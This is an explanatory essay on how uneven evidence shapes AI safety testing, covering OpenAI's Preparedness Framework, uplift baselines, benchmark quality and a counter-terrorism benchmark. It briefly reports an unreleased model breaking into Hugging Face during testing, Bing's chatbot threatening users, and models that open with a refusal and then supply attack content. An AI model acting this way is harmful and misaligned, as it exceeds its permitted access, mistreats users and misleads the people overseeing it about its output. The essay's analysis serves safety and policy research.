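# Measurable and Hypothetical AI Harms: How Uneven Evidence Shapes What Gets Tested

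## Two kinds of AI-enabled harm and the evidence for each

People can use artificial intelligence (AI) to commit familiar crimes more often or more effectively, and it may also enable them to do harm that nobody in their position could have done before. Police forces, banks and security companies keep records of familiar crimes such as fraud and hacking. A pandemic started by an amateur with a chatbot's help would be a new kind of harm, and there are no records of one because it has never happened. AI developers and government testers therefore have very different information about the two kinds of harm when they decide which dangers to examine before a model comes out.

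The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review written with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes the evidence as uneven. Researchers now have solid observations on harms from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity, but for risks that depend on future capabilities they rely on modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. Governments therefore face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed.

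### Amplified and net-new harm

An amplified harm is one that already happens without AI and that AI makes more frequent, cheaper or more effective. Investment scams, which are far older than computers, are one example. A swindler wins someone's trust, often by posing as an adviser or a well-known financier, and talks the victim into investing savings in a scheme that does not exist. A language model lets the swindler write to more people in more languages, and voice-cloning software lets them impersonate someone the victim knows. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, people mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time.

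A net-new harm is one that a given actor could not cause, at a given scale or for a given cost, without advanced AI. The standard example is a novice who makes a known pathogen. It appears in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025), which the company uses to decide which dangers to test for and what safeguards they require. A model reaches the framework's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the subject) create a known biological or chemical threat.

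Trained specialists could already make this pathogen, so the only new element is who is making it. Whether a harm counts as amplified or net-new therefore depends partly on how one describes the case. Fraud in general is amplified, but one swindler holding a million tailored conversations at once might count as net-new because of the scale. OpenAI's thresholds cover both kinds of harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of version 2, defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented ones. In cybersecurity, the danger from High capability is largely more attacks of existing kinds.

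Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI model than with the other tools available. Its size therefore depends on which other tools are counted, and developers disagree about which to include. OpenAI's biological threshold compares a novice who has a model with one who has unlimited use of the tools of 2021. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), an industry association's survey of its members' policies, shows how other developers' baselines differed in mid-2025. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk. Microsoft compared each model with whatever was currently available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Meta also counted other companies' most advanced models among the existing tools.

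Comparing each new model only with those already on the market can hide a large increase in risk that builds up in small steps, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose each of five successive models raises the success rate on a harmful task by 10% relative to the model before it. No single release looks alarming, but the fifth model's success rate is about 61% above the starting rate. Comparing every model with the same fixed baseline avoids this problem, but may lead a developer to withhold a model whose dangerous abilities people can already get elsewhere.

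### How OpenAI selects the risks it tracks

OpenAI reserves its strictest procedures for "tracked" capabilities, which it measures each time it decides whether, how and with what safeguards to release a model. A capability qualifies only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria.

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the most advanced AI to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: it can construct or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
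3. Severe: the path ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Net new: the outcome "cannot currently be realized as described" with "existing tools and resources", such as those of 2021, "but without access to frontier AI". A parenthesis widens the definition: "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost".
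5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Investment scams as swindlers ordinarily run them fail the fourth test, since they flourished in 2021. The novice with a pathogen passes it.

These criteria may not last much longer. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework. During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and there were early signs that another, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Even so, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*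 (2026), the safety documentation for models it released in November, has the same three tracked categories as version 2: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

In the second criterion, OpenAI calls a harm "measurable" if somebody can build a capability evaluation for it, which is a test of what a model can do. Such a test doesn't measure harm in the world, as a bank does when it counts the money its customers lose to fraud. OpenAI's biological tests, for example, cover the information a person would need at five stages of creating a weapon, from the first idea to release, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work. A model can take these tests today even though no novice has ever succeeded in creating such a weapon.

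A harm with no recorded cases can therefore qualify as measurable, and OpenAI intends this. In a footnote to the framework, OpenAI calls past deployment an important source of information about existing risks, but adds that net-new risks may call for significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". The criterion can also exclude a danger because no adequate test exists. If a capability needs more work before anyone can measure it rigorously, OpenAI may place it on a separate list for research.

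Results on these tests affect which safeguards developers add to their models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a system card passage in which OpenAI rated both new models High for biology and chemistry. Under version 2, a model with that rating needs strong safeguards before release. Bengio and colleagues describe several developers that added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that a model would help novices make weapons.

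It is harder to show that test scores "closely track" harm. If a developer had a test of how well models write fraudulent letters, it could in principle check whether models with higher scores lead to more victims. For the novice's pathogen, there are no outcomes to compare with the scores, so the link between test and harm depends on the judgement of the biologists who designed the test.

### The arithmetic of added harm

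A short formula shows what is missing in each case. The baseline is the amount of harm that would occur without AI. The uplift ratio is the amount that occurs with AI, divided by the baseline. Then:

harm added by AI = baseline × (uplift ratio − 1)

Suppose scammers would cheat 10,000 people a year without AI and 12,500 with it. The ratio is 1.25, and AI has added 2,500 victims. A ratio below 1 would mean that AI had prevented more harm than it caused. This could happen with hacking, where Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

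Crime statistics show only the total, 12,500, which is the baseline multiplied by the ratio. The total would be the same if the baseline were 12,400 and AI had added 100 victims, or if the baseline were 5,000 and AI had added 7,500, so nobody can calculate the ratio from the total alone. Attribution is the problem of working out what share of an observed harm would not have happened without AI. That share is 1 − 1/ratio, which is a fifth if the ratio is 1.25 and half if it is 2.

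Evidence that a criminal used AI does not show that the crime depended on it. A swindler who drafted a letter with a chatbot might have written a slightly worse one by hand and cheated the same person. This limits what one can learn from misuse reports, in which developers describe people they caught using their models for harm. The total amount of harm is also less certain than it appears. Bengio and colleagues find no comprehensive, reliable statistics on harm from fake content. Most of the evidence comes from databases of individual incidents, and victims of AI-driven fraud often keep quiet out of embarrassment.

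For the pathogen, researchers can at least approximate the ratio with an uplift study, an experiment that compares people with and without AI on a safe stand-in for the harmful task. If the group with AI succeeds twice as often, the ratio is 2, and by the formula AI adds as much harm as the baseline. That means one extra outbreak per century if novices would otherwise have caused one per century, or one extra per 10,000 years if they would have caused one per 10,000 years. The same experimental result can therefore give estimates of added harm that differ a hundredfold, depending on the baseline.

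The ratio from an experiment is also not quite the one the formula needs, because the amount of harm depends on how many people try as well as how often they succeed. If AI doubles the success rate and triples the number of people who try, the harm rises sixfold, but an experiment that recruits its own participants measures only the doubling. An experiment that uses a safe stand-in may also leave out steps that would stop a real attacker, such as obtaining materials, and so overstate the effect.

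The formula doesn't work for the purest case of net-new harm, in which no novice could ever have succeeded without AI, because the baseline is zero and the ratio is undefined. An analyst then has to estimate the rate of harm with AI directly. One way is expert elicitation, a structured way to collect and combine numerical judgements from specialists. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts this with nuclear engineering, where analysts can often start from past component failure rates. Developers' estimates of extreme AI risks are mostly qualitative, and the numerical ones often come from consulting experts.

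### Four years without an event

By December 2026, the public had been using ChatGPT and its rivals for about four years, and nobody had recorded a pandemic that an amateur started with their help. The danger may be small, but four years without a recorded case is weak evidence that it is.

If events occur independently at a steady average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−λt). The highest rate that can't be ruled out at 95% confidence after t years without an event is the one that makes this chance 5%. That happens when λt is about 3, so λ is about 3/t. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Medical researchers use it when no serious side effects appear in a drug trial. If none of 1,500 patients has one, the true frequency could still be as high as 3 in 1,500, or 1 in 500.

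For four years without an event, the limit is 3/4 a year, or three events every four years. Hardly anyone believes the true rate is that high, but four years without an event are not enough on their own to rule it out. If such pandemics came once a decade on average, which would be catastrophic, there would still be about a 67% chance of four years without one. At one a century, the chance would be 96%. Lowering the limit to one a century would take 300 years without an event.

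The absence of such pandemics since 2022 does refute some forecasts. If a forecast made that year of two per year had been right, the chance of four years passing without one would have been about 1 in 3,000. But the absence does little to distinguish a forecast of "never" from one of "once a decade". Fraud is at the opposite extreme. If 10,000 independent cases are expected each year, chance typically moves the total by about 100, so a rise of 500 stands out within a year, though its cause may remain in dispute.

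The estimate also assumes a steady rate, which is doubtful because models improved enormously between 2022 and 2026. For most of the period without events, the systems were much weaker than present ones. If only the last year is a fair guide to current models, the limit rises to three events a year. The absence of events also has several possible explanations. The models may have been too weak, or the safeguards may have worked. People who intended harm may not have tried, or may have tried and been stopped by practical obstacles. Bengio and colleagues say it remains difficult to assess how far material barriers still hold such people back. These explanations have very different implications for the next model, and a count of zero is not enough to distinguish between them.

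For harms already on record, such as fraud, evaluators thus know the total but not how much of it is due to AI. For harms that have not been observed, they have at best an estimate of how much AI multiplies the risk, without a baseline risk to apply it to. People disagree about whether this skews testing, and there are four main views. Some think testing favors harms that can be counted, at the expense of dangers that have left no record. Others think it favors imagined catastrophes and gives too little attention to frauds and break-ins with real victims. A third group does not see the unequal evidence as a fault, because frequent harms call for statistics and monitoring, while rare and irreversible ones call for experiments and models of how they might come about. A fourth holds that the difference shrinks when a model is released, because all the harm it might do, including fraud, is still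 in the future and the developer can only forecast it.

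## The view that testing favours what can be counted

On one view, people who test AI systems favour what they can count. This view combines two claims. The first is that harms with statistics behind them, such as fraud, attract attention and money, while harms that have not yet happened, such as an AI-assisted outbreak, are neglected until there is proof. The second is that even testers who take such an outbreak seriously may give a model a multiple-choice virology quiz, when a laboratory experiment with people would measure the danger much more directly. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a company could spend its whole testing budget on catastrophic risks and still use poor methods.

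### The drunkard's search and the McNamara fallacy

The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where it is easiest to look. The name comes from a joke about a drunk who dropped his keys in the park but looks for them under a street lamp because the light is better there. The oldest printed version in O'Toole's *Joke* (2013), a post to a linguists' mailing list, appeared in the Boston Herald on 24 May 1924. In it, a man searches Copley Square for a two-dollar bill he lost on Atlantic Avenue. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan brought the story into social science with his 1964 book *The Conduct of Inquiry*. He called the habit "the principle of the drunkard's search" and thought it had spoiled a good deal of behavioural research.

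The McNamara fallacy is about what people conclude after measuring what is easy to measure. Daniel Yankelovich, an American opinion researcher, coined the term in a 1971 speech to sales executives in New York, warning them about marketing by numbers. He described four steps. The first is to measure whatever is easy to measure, which he thought was fine as far as it went. The second is to disregard everything else or give it an arbitrary value, and the third is to presume that it isn't important. The fourth, which he called "suicide", is to say that "what can't be easily measured really doesn't exist".

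Yankelovich had in mind Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968. The United States was not trying to conquer North Vietnam, so its army could not judge progress by territory gained and counted enemy dead instead. The counts were unreliable, sometimes included unarmed civilians, and left out how many Vietnamese people were willing to go on resisting. Early in 1962, by one account, the Air Force general Edward Lansdale told McNamara that his list of measures needed an "x-factor", the feelings of ordinary rural people. McNamara pencilled it in, then rubbed it out and sarcastically told Lansdale that he couldn't measure it.

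An AI company that runs only the tests a computer can mark may miss dangers those tests don't cover. Four years without a recorded attack are weak evidence that none will come. If the company treats them as a sign of safety, it has reached Yankelovich's third or fourth step, in which whatever can't easily be measured is presumed unimportant or nonexistent.

### How good data can narrow a search

Economists have looked for evidence that the habit in the joke exists. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which it arises among people who reason perfectly well. In an example with made-up numbers, ten researchers choose among ten projects in two rounds. Each project has a 10% chance of being worth 10, a 20% chance of being worth 3, and is otherwise worthless. Several people can choose the same project, and each receives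 its full value. After the first round, everyone learns what the chosen projects were worth.

If nobody knows anything at the start, the ten spread out and try all the projects, earning 1.6 each on average in the first round. In the second round, they can all move to the best project found, which brings each of them about 7.5 on average, for a total of 9.1. If everyone knows from the start that one particular project is worth 3, picking it twice guarantees 6. Someone who tries an unknown project alone can expect 1.6 in the first round and 3.7 in the second, or 5.3 in total. So everyone picks the known project and earns 6, and nobody finds a project worth 10. If they had spread out, the group would have found one about 65% of the time.

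Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the prediction in an online experiment with five options. When they revealed a middling option in advance, groups earned 5% less than groups with no information and were 56% less likely to find the best option. Revealing a poor option made no significant difference, and revealing an excellent one helped. They then examined research on the genetic causes of 3,864 diseases. Where scientists had found a moderately promising gene before 2000, they were 16 percentage points less likely to make a major breakthrough afterwards than where all the early leads had been poor. The result held when the economists used genetic overlaps between humans and mice, which make some genes cheaper to study, to separate the effect of early data from other differences between diseases.

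By this account, data about one option does the most harm when that option looks fairly good, because it discourages the search for better ones. A virology quiz fits that description because it is cheap and somewhat informative. Once someone has written it, every developer can use it, while whoever invents a better test bears the cost alone. This is only an analogy, because researchers looking for genes and AI testers work under different pressures. Hoelzemann and colleagues also found that competition weakens the effect, and AI developers do compete, though perhaps not over who has the best safety tests.

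### The dispute over evidence-based policy

The claim about subjects was publicly disputed in 2024 during the debate over SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of large AI models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed the bill, partly because they said there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". In *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy*, published that September, the Stanford computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies, because a law passed without a clear understanding of the danger may do more harm than good.

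Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that the existing evidence is a biased sample of the dangers. Companies decide what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023. Some effects are also harder to study than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult a group of people, but subtler prejudices survive in the associations it makes. Some disasters have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it was destroyed on its tenth, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect warnings. A government that acts only on strong evidence will neglect dangers that the evidence leaves out. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies delayed regulation for decades by calling for more proof.

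Casper and colleagues think governments should consider evidence, but they distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from "process" rules, which govern how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. They think it is a reason to adopt a process rule quickly, because the rule would produce the missing information. They list fifteen such measures, including registration of powerful models, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and prompt incident reports.

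In response to concerns that such rules would be a burden or lead to heavier ones, Casper and colleagues say that the biggest developers have already promised to do the most demanding items on the list. If heavier rules did follow, it would be because the new information had persuaded legislators, which is a proper use of evidence.

Bommasani and the same co-authors, with three more, set out their position again in *Science* in July 2025, and much of it is close to their critics'. They acknowledge that the tobacco and oil industries exploited uncertainty to delay action, and that what counts as evidence differs by field, with health policy relying on trials and observational data while economic policy also uses theory and forecasts. They want governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more, collect reports of harm and protect outside researchers, so that evidence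 arrives sooner. *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, an announcement from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, adds that governments should help scientists reach consensus, including on what remains uncertain. The *Science* article also lists its authors' company ties, which Casper and colleagues had complained were missing for five of the original seventeen.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, likewise counts modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence alongside observed harms. A high standard of proof would therefore rule out dangers that have never occurred only if officials accepted observed harms alone as evidence.

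The two groups still disagree about testing before release, which Bommasani and co-authors would encourage and Casper and colleagues would let governments compel. The *Science* article also asks for evidence of "marginal risk", the danger AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. That is sensible for fraud, at least in principle. For a harm with a baseline of zero, the evidence has to come from experiments and judgement, and neither group settles how good an experiment must be before a government acts on it.

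This dispute only partly supports the claim about which subjects get tested. It concerns laws, and a legislature's demand for proof need not determine what a company tests. OpenAI's requirement that a tracked risk be "net new" steers its testing away from well-documented harms, since it excludes ordinary scams, which have the most victims on record. Demands for proof also count against any harm that is hard to document, whether or not it has already happened. Jacob Helberg, a technology policy adviser, said there "hasn't been massive evidence" of discrimination by AI, in one of the statements that Casper and colleagues criticise. Their own main example of a neglected, hard-to-measure effect is subtle prejudice in present-day models.

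### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

The claim about methods has better evidence. Much of it concerns benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and judged that most rely on preset prompts "optimized for ease of measurement".

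They sorted the 210 benchmarks by how well researchers already understood the risk. In 170 of them, or 81%, the designers had specified both the danger and the prompts meant to trigger it, such as a fixed list of known tricks for getting round a model's refusals. Another 33 searched for new examples of a familiar problem. Five covered failures that machine-learning researchers have documented but safety testers seldom examine, such as models doing worse on data unlike their training data. Only two could turn up something nobody had foreseen. So fewer than a fifth of the benchmarks can surprise the people who run them. Only 72 include a statement of which risks they leave out.

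The scoring is also coarse. Yu and colleagues found that 166 benchmarks rely mainly or wholly on the share of items a model passes or fails. Only 36 distinguish more serious harms from less serious ones, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the grades. Under pass-or-fail scoring, a model that gives one insulting answer can get the same score as a model that gives one usable recipe for a poison.

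To show how far such a score can be from what happens in use, Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests. They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. On a benchmark it refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, so it let through about seven times as many of the latter. But in a large collection of real conversations, requests for sexual content were more than a hundred times as common. The formula gives about one unrefused self-harm request in 90,000 queries, and one for sexual content in 110, a gap of roughly 800 to one. (The paper prints a smaller figure for sexual content, which does not follow from its own formula.)

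The correction works only for frequent harms. The formula has no term for severity, and hardly anyone asks a chatbot how to start a pandemic, so it would put that danger near zero. A tester who used it to decide what to examine would be relying on counts of requests, much as McNamara relied on counts of bodies. Yu and colleagues don't recommend that and want testers to estimate severity too.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about the link between scores and harm. Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ren and others, who found that many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general ability. With such a benchmark, a developer could make a model more capable and report that it had become safer. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities that more than 100 conference participants helped to draft, attributes the difficulty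 of creating good standard tests to the "inability of research benchmarks to capture complexities in the real world". Casper was one of its writing coordinators, so it is not a fully independent source. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* makes the same criticism about usefulness, arguing that people treat benchmark scores as a proxy for how well a system will work in practice, often without enough evidence that the two are related.

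For catastrophic harms, many steps separate a test score from actual harm. A high score on a virology quiz shows that a model can correctly answer questions about things a weapon-maker would need to know. It doesn't show whether a novice could get that knowledge from the model, use it in a laboratory and produce something that works, so some researchers run laboratory trials with people.

These findings establish that many safety benchmarks measure harm poorly, but they are weaker evidence that testers are biased. Yu and colleagues surveyed benchmarks in the research literature, and a developer may ignore most of these when deciding on a release. The right share of open-ended tests is also unclear. Some imbalance is unavoidable, because nobody can write a fixed test for a failure that nobody has imagined.

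### When a preference for measurable things is a bias

Looking where the light is good can be reasonable. *Looking under the lamppost* (2023), a short post on the blog The Universe of Disco, points out that the joke depends on the man knowing he lost his wallet in the dark. If he doesn't know where he lost it, he should look under the lamp first, as long as he is prepared to search the alley later.

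Suppose there is a 30% chance that the wallet is under the lamp and a 70% chance that it is in the alley. If the wallet is under the lamp, an hour's search there will find it 90% of the time. If it is in the dark alley, an hour's search there will find it only 20% of the time. The first hour under the lamp therefore has a 27% chance of success, against 14% for the alley. If that hour fails, the chance that the wallet is under the lamp drops to about 4%. A second hour there would succeed less than 4% of the time, against about 19% for an hour in the alley, so it is reasonable to search under the lamp first but biased to stay there for a second hour.

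For a safety test, the equivalent question is how much the result could improve a decision. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model would give real help to an attacker. If it would, releasing it without safeguards would do $100 million of harm on average. Safeguards that prevent the harm cost $5 million. Without more information, the developer should buy them, because the expected harm is $10 million. A test is worth paying for only if it might show that the safeguards are unnecessary.

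Suppose every dangerous model scores high on a quiz, but so do 80% of harmless ones. The new model then has an 18% chance of scoring low, in which case the developer saves its $5 million, so the quiz is worth $0.9 million. A laboratory trial that also catches every dangerous model, but raises a false alarm for only 10% of harmless ones, would clear the new model 81% of the time and is worth about $4 million. If the trial costs $2 million and the quiz almost nothing, a developer that runs only the quiz makes a mistake that costs it over $1 million on average. If the trial costs $4 million, the quiz is the better buy, and choosing it doesn't show bias. A quiz on which every new model scores high is worth nothing, because the developer knows the result beforehand.

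Testing the claim about methods would require running cheap and expensive tests on the same series of models and comparing the results, since testers' heavy use of quizzes is not enough to show whether it is true. The claim would be false if the cheap tests predicted the results of the expensive ones so well that the expensive ones would hardly ever have changed a decision about safeguards. It would also weaken the claim if testers regularly dropped a quiz once every new model did well on it and spent the money on something harder.

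The claim about subjects can be checked by counting the hours or money spent on testing for each type of harm. If the claim is right, harms with good statistics should get more than their share. If most of the effort went to dangers with no recorded cases, people who hold this view could still argue that those dangers deserve even more, but they could no longer say that testing follows the statistics.

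## The view that testing favours imagined catastrophes

Some specialists in terrorism argue that developers and governments concentrate on disasters that have never happened, such as an engineered plague or a machine that escapes human control, and neglect people who already use chatbots to plan attacks or swindle strangers. Adam Hadley, executive director of Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorist activity online, argues that AI has reversed the usual difficulty of persuading officials to prepare for huge but unlikely disasters. In his view, those disasters now get the attention and the budgets, while fraud, radicalisation and child sexual exploitation, which are already widespread, are treated as problems for society at large.

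Hadley adds that companies that really believed in a danger to human existence would stop, or at least agree to slow down. But Hadley acknowledges that competition could keep them going even if the danger were real.

### Where the money and attention go

Hadley says that billions of dollars support research on existential scenarios but gives no breakdown, so it is hard to tell how lopsided the spending is. Written policies are easier to check. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) found that none of the main risk frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind treats terrorism as a separate risk. OpenAI's mentions terrorists only as possible users of weapons of mass destruction. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models likewise names such weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but not terrorism.

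Developers also test for extremism outside these frameworks, which set their strictest safeguards. Heath notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists extremism among the forbidden content covered by its tests, and that Anthropic's testers tried extremist scenarios on its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. An ordinary bomb plot is unlikely to qualify as a tracked risk under OpenAI's framework, because it is neither severe enough nor new enough.

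Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, also object to spending scarce money and officials' attention on preparing for hypothetical catastrophes. But they apply the argument to all AI-enabled terrorism, including the everyday kind that worries Hadley. They find limited evidence that chatbots have made terrorists much more capable, and they think hostile states and organised criminals may do far more damage with AI. If they are right, money spent on testing whether chatbots will help bombers might also do more good elsewhere.

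### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism paid for and built the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark and announced the first results in a press release, *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (1 July 2026). Its staff listed about 150 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them on 27 models. Twenty-three of the models were open-weight and four were closed, meaning that users can reach them only through the developer's service. The testers sent each request once, in English, and graded the single answer. They didn't argue with refusals or try known tricks for getting round them.

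The testers worded requests in three ways: the user openly meant harm, gave no harmful purpose, or claimed to be a researcher. To judge whether an answer gave "usable uplift", they used software to run equivalent web searches and compared the answer with what a competent person could find in a similar time.

About a third of the nearly 2,500 answers passed that test. The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases they began with a refusal or a warning but then supplied the content, so a tester who read only the opening words would have counted those answers as safe. If the outright refusals gave no help, roughly three-quarters of the other answers were useful to an attacker.

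Models complied with 17% of openly harmful requests and 42% when the testers presented the same technical content as research. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and buying firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about avoiding detection and about using AI agents to plan or carry out operations.

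Some of this unevenness may be sensible, since instructions for a bomb are more dangerous than advice about knives. The result for improvised chemical weapons is harder to defend, because they belong to a category that developers say they take especially seriously. It also doesn't fit the idea that models are safe against catastrophic weapons and careless about everyday ones.

The sample is small for such comparisons. If the testers spread their prompts evenly, each model answered about 92, or three or four on each subject, which is little more than one question in three wordings. The gap between explosives and knives could partly reflect how the testers phrased a few questions. The overall figure also includes two models whose safeguards outsiders had removed. These complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If all those answers were useful, the other 25 models gave usable help about 28% of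 the time. The average also weights every model equally, however many people use it.

Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor, because a real attacker could rephrase a request or keep asking. That is reasonable for what a determined person could get out of a model, but the results don't set a floor on harm, because nobody ran an uplift study to see whether the answers would make people better attackers. Hadley complains that harms already under way go unmeasured, but the benchmark doesn't measure them either. It combines a capability evaluation with a test of willingness, and its link to actual attacks depends on expert judgement, as it does for a virology quiz.

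The organisation that wrote the questions and graded the answers also campaigns for developers to treat terrorism as a separate category, and offers to help them build its list into their tests. Its claim to have built the first benchmark of this kind also needs qualifying. Heath mentions a 2024 study from West Point, the US military academy, that analysed 2,250 requests across five platforms, and a 2025 benchmark called XGuard with 3,840 prompts. Both found that safeguards failed at meaningful rates, but neither was a recurring test that could be run on new models as they came out.

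### Whether information is what attackers lack

Terrorists kill thousands of people every year with guns and explosives, while chemical and biological attacks are rare and no terrorist has yet carried out a nuclear or radiological one. In *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion piece for the news site Breaking Defense, the Washington defence analyst Ryan Brobst (2026) concludes that AI is most likely to contribute to violence by making conventional attacks more effective. AI companies have spent a year hiring specialists in weapons of mass destruction, refer to these weapons repeatedly in risk reports and give grants to organisations that work on them. Brobst approves of work on these weapons but sees relatively little similar activity on conventional threats, and objects to the imbalance.

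Brobst compares two American bombings to show what better information could do. The Boston Marathon bombers made small, crude devices from instructions in an al-Qaeda magazine. The Oklahoma City bombers, who had learned from military training, weapons manuals and a novel, built a device weighing thousands of pounds that killed 168 people. Brobst attributes the difference largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can help with.

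The comparison is good evidence that competent attackers kill more people, but it doesn't show that a chatbot would have made the Boston bombers competent. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Byman and Subrahmanian (2026) agree that many attacks fail through inexperience and poor logistics. They doubt AI can remove those obstacles, and expect it to make low-level attackers modestly more competent. They think AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary" and will come mostly through propaganda, recruitment, fraud and routine support.

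People who doubt that an amateur could start a pandemic also point to practical obstacles, so anyone who makes that argument needs to explain why such obstacles matter less for a truck bomb. The obvious explanation is that bombs are much easier to make than pathogens. That makes an attack more likely, but it also means a chatbot would help less, because people have been making bombs without one for more than a century.

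Broekaert and Clarke's study of Islamic State supporters' online discussions, *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* (2026), also supports Brobst only in part. They found that the supporters used AI mainly for propaganda and translation. Some discussed using it for explosives or drones, but serious ideas were more common than working results. Broekaert and Clarke conclude that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but the likelier ones only moderately more severe, although small gains can add up. If so, the likelier attacks may still do more damage in total, but testers who want to know where AI makes the most difference have a reason to look at the worst cases.

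Brobst asks developers to give conventional weapons "a similar level of importance" to weapons of mass destruction, to hire people who understand them, and to consider how likely each threat is as well as how severe. Brobst says developers should also help the authorities find suspicious accounts, even when the users haven't clearly broken any rules. Above all, Brobst wants models to be more careful about translating weapons manuals and designing replacement parts, and gives the example of militants in Africa who capture a Russian heavy machine gun and learn to use it after an AI model translates the manual into Bambara. This example is also imaginary, although each step is possible with current technology.

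### How scenarios without data gain priority

If fear of fraud is exaggerated, crime figures will eventually show it. But a few years without a pandemic can't show that fear of one is exaggerated, because everyone expected pandemics to be rare. When no evidence contradicts a scenario, people may give it higher priority because it is vivid and terrible.

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin describe one way this could happen, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein named an "availability cascade". Someone voices a fear, others repeat it, and it comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, British prime minister Tony Blair warned Parliament about the link between terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. In 2009, President Obama warned that al-Qaeda wanted to launch a cyberattack on the United States. Nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive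 cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, while terrorists have taken up knives and vehicles as weapons.

These examples are easy to pick with hindsight, and others point the other way. Broekaert and Clarke treat the attacks of 11 September 2001 as the classic case of a disaster that past experience gave no reason to expect. They also quote the terrorism analyst Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, who admits dismissing early warnings about drones. He had pictured terrorists flying aircraft like the American military's, which would be easy to shoot down, but the Islamic State adapted small, cheap ones instead. The warnings were right, and the sceptics missed the threat because they had imagined a grander version of it.

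In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give a statistical reason why exaggerated forecasts of rare events can persist. They were writing about human extinction, but the reasoning applies to other rare disasters. The Brier score, a common way to score forecasters, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 1,000 events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly, none will happen. Each forecast then adds 0.0001 to the forecaster's score, for a total of 0.1, which is less than the 0.25 that anyone gets for giving even odds on a single election.

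A forecaster can be wrong by a factor of 10,000 about rare events and still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example of two forecasters who both know every true probability, but one never forecasts below 1%. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the other would get the better Brier score. Another common scoring rule, the logarithmic score, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so forecasters who are unsure have a reason to choose the upper end of their range.

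But the Brier score also fails to reveal underestimates. Someone who says one in a million when the true probability is one in a thousand would have an excellent record too. The argument shows that track records can't settle whether a forecast of a rare disaster is right, but not that such forecasts are too high. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that they are, partly because people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting its dangers.

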